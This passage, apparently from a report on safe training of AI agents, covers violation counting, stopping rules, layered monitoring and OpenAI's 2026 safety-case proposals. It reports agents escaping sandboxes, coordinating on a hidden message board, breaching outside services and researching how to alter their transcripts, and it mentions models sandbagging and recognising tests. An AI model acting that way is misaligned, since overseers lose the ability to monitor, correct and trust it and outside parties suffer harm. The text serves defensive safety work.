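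This shows that a model can resist training in this way, but not that any model has done so of its own accord. Jang and colleagues found that current models could reason about such strategies but had little tendency to act on them. Simple methods could detect the models that had learned to underperform, including monitoring their reasoning, monitoring only their actions, and adding small random changes to their internal weights. Training on examples of good work quickly recovered the hidden abilities. A more capable model might conceal its strategy better than these models, which learned a simple one from researchers.

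A run without violations may mean that the agent is behaving well or that it is exploring very little. The designer should therefore record how varied the agent's attempts are and check whether training has tested the behaviour that the principal wants.

### Approving a run

Before a run starts, the designer should list the actions that nobody could undo and decide how to prevent each one. The list has to cover other people's property and any service that agents share. For a training run of the file assistant, it might begin like this:

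| Action | Can anyone undo it? | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Move a file to the bin | Yes, until someone empties the bin | Allow it and record it |
| Delete a file permanently | No | Train only on copies of drives |
| Send a file to someone outside | No | Cut off the network, and stop the run at the first attempt |
| Change the backup settings | Only if someone notices before the next loss | Keep the settings where the agent can't reach them |
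| Leave data where another agent can read it | Not once the other agent has acted on it | Give each agent separate storage, and search for messages |

The designer should also check that each task has an acceptable solution, because otherwise the agent can earn reward only by cheating. For example, an assistant told to free 50 gigabytes on a drive with only 10 gigabytes of unneeded files should earn full marks for reporting that it can't.

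Someone has to count violations during the run, much as Safety Gym counted the harm done while learning. A test at the end can miss them, because the agent may no longer meet the conditions that provoked them or may recognise that it is being tested. The count should include blocked attempts, because even a barrier that stops nearly all of them will probably let one through if the agent keeps trying. thezvi makes a similar point in criticising OpenAI's guidelines, arguing that an intent or attempt should count as an incident even if something prevents it or the agent abandons it for strategic reasons.

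### What a clean record proves

Suppose the agent completes n episodes without a violation. If each episode independently has a probability p of containing one, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that would still produce a clean record at least 5% of the time is approximately 3/n. After 10,000 clean episodes, the designer can therefore be 95% confident that the violation rate is below about 3 in 10,000. That would still allow 3,000 violations in ten million episodes:

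| Clean episodes | Upper limit on the violation rate (95% confidence) | Violations this allows in ten million episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 30 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

A designer who can't accept even a few violations would need a clean record several times longer than the planned run. For irreversible harm, the designer therefore has to rely on barriers that make it impossible or at least limit its size. Counting violations is more useful when people can correct them.

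The calculation also depends on three conditions that the cases of 2026 put in doubt:

- **The monitor notices every violation.** If it notices only half, 10,000 apparently clean episodes allow a rate of 6 in 10,000.
- **The episodes are independent.** On a message board, one agent's discovery becomes available to all the others. If 10,000 episodes ran in 20 batches whose agents could communicate, the designer may really have only 20 independent observations. These would limit the chance of trouble to about 14% per batch.
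- **The agent and its tasks stay the same.** Training changes the agent, so a clean start is weak evidence about the millionth episode. Similarly, a clean record on solvable tasks is weak evidence about impossible ones.

The designer can deal with the last problem by counting violations separately for each stage of training and each kind of task.

### Stopping rules and alarms

Before a run starts, a designer should decide what will stop it. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders knew that agents in a test were using an improvised message board, but no rule required them to stop the run. By August, the company had such a rule. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) explains that the monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. Staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that a likely breach of a critical security boundary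 is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

Even this can take an hour, and in the July incident the agents averaged nearly 600 messages and files an hour. An assistant deleting ten files a second would clear all 1,000 of its owner's files in under two minutes. Only a barrier can prevent harm that a single step completes, because a stopping rule can only limit harm that builds up slowly.

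For minor violations, the designer can set a threshold. Suppose the designer permits an average of one reversible violation per 10,000 episodes and stops the run whenever a block of 10,000 contains four or more. At the permitted rate, a block reaches the threshold by chance about 2% of the time, or around 19 needless stops in ten million episodes. If the true rate rises to ten per block, the rule stops the run within the first such block 99% of the time.

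Rare violations also make it hard for people to take alerts seriously. Suppose 100 episodes in a million contain a violation, and a monitor catches 90% of these but also flags 1% of the rest. It raises about 10,000 false alarms and only 90 real ones. If a second monitor with the same error rates but independent errors reviews each alert, about 100 false alarms and 81 real ones remain. People can examine that many, but the two monitors miss 19 violations instead of 10.

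OpenAI's monitoring system works in layers. Small classifiers look for patterns in the model's internal activity, other models then review its reasoning and actions, and investigating agents examine the whole record before deciding whether to call a person. According to Help Net Security, this adds about 20% to the computing used for the model runs being monitored.

### Testing the alarm and the stop

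A designer can test an alarm on past incidents. According to Business Today, OpenAI replayed the July activity with its new monitoring in place. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

The replay is encouraging, but it is an easier test than a new incident would be, because OpenAI built the system after studying the incident it replayed. Agents under closer monitoring might also have acted differently. The September breach is better evidence because nobody arranged it. The alarm went off within minutes, but by then the agent had reached the internet.

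The designer has to test the stop as well as the alarm, by staging harmless violations at times the responders don't expect and measuring how long it takes for every process to halt, including any that the agent started elsewhere. After ten successful drills in a row, the designer can be 95% confident only that the stop fails less than 26% of the time. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 successful drills in a row. Some drills should take place when stopping would do damage, such as when a server is half shut down, to check that the fallback action works.

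Investigators need records that the agent can't change. The July agents researched how to alter their transcripts, which is a good reason to store the records where no one can overwrite them.

### Safety cases for training

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed making such precautions a formal requirement. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable, like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI treats this as a long-term aim and concedes that matching the rigour of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult because new behaviour emerges as models improve.

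The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists many of the proposed measures:

- Developers review training tasks by hand and with AI agents, and adjust graders to penalise attempts to exploit the environment.
- They track whether the model recognises tests, and set thresholds at which this blocks further progress.
- Automated graders can't see the model's step-by-step reasoning, so training doesn't teach the model to hide its intentions there.
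- Partly trained models try to break out of the sandboxes so that developers can find and close gaps.
- Developers keep transcripts in write-once storage.
- A serious alert calls a person and automatically pauses the affected run.

The guidelines cover training by reinforcement learning but not a model's later use. They call for written dissents and for approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. thezvi would add the board and members of technical staff, so that no single level of management holds all the power to veto a run. He considers the guidelines far better than existing practice but doubts that following all of them would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. Among other things, he worries that they rely on a list of risks, which may omit some, as the file assistant's prior omitted irreplaceable files.

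Critics also question what the safety case should prove. Sean Heelan, whom thezvi quotes, complained that OpenAI assumes its training must go ahead and tries to minimise incidents, when it should first guarantee that it won't interfere with other businesses. thezvi would accept some expected interference if OpenAI could easily pay for the possible damage and did pay, but he does not extend this to unlimited damage. His distinction resembles the one between recoverable errors and traps, except that here the losses fall on people who never agreed to the run.

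By November, OpenAI had tightened its practice further. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to employee use, and again before public release. The company now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. During training, when it is least sure how a model will behave, it relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring. Teams of its strongest models continually try to escape or to contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from.

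Outside assessors have begun to check some of this work. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. It will first assess the claim that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, which bears directly on the dispute over what caused the July attack.

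thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that they don't have the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for its conclusions, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any such removal affects what readers are able to judge.
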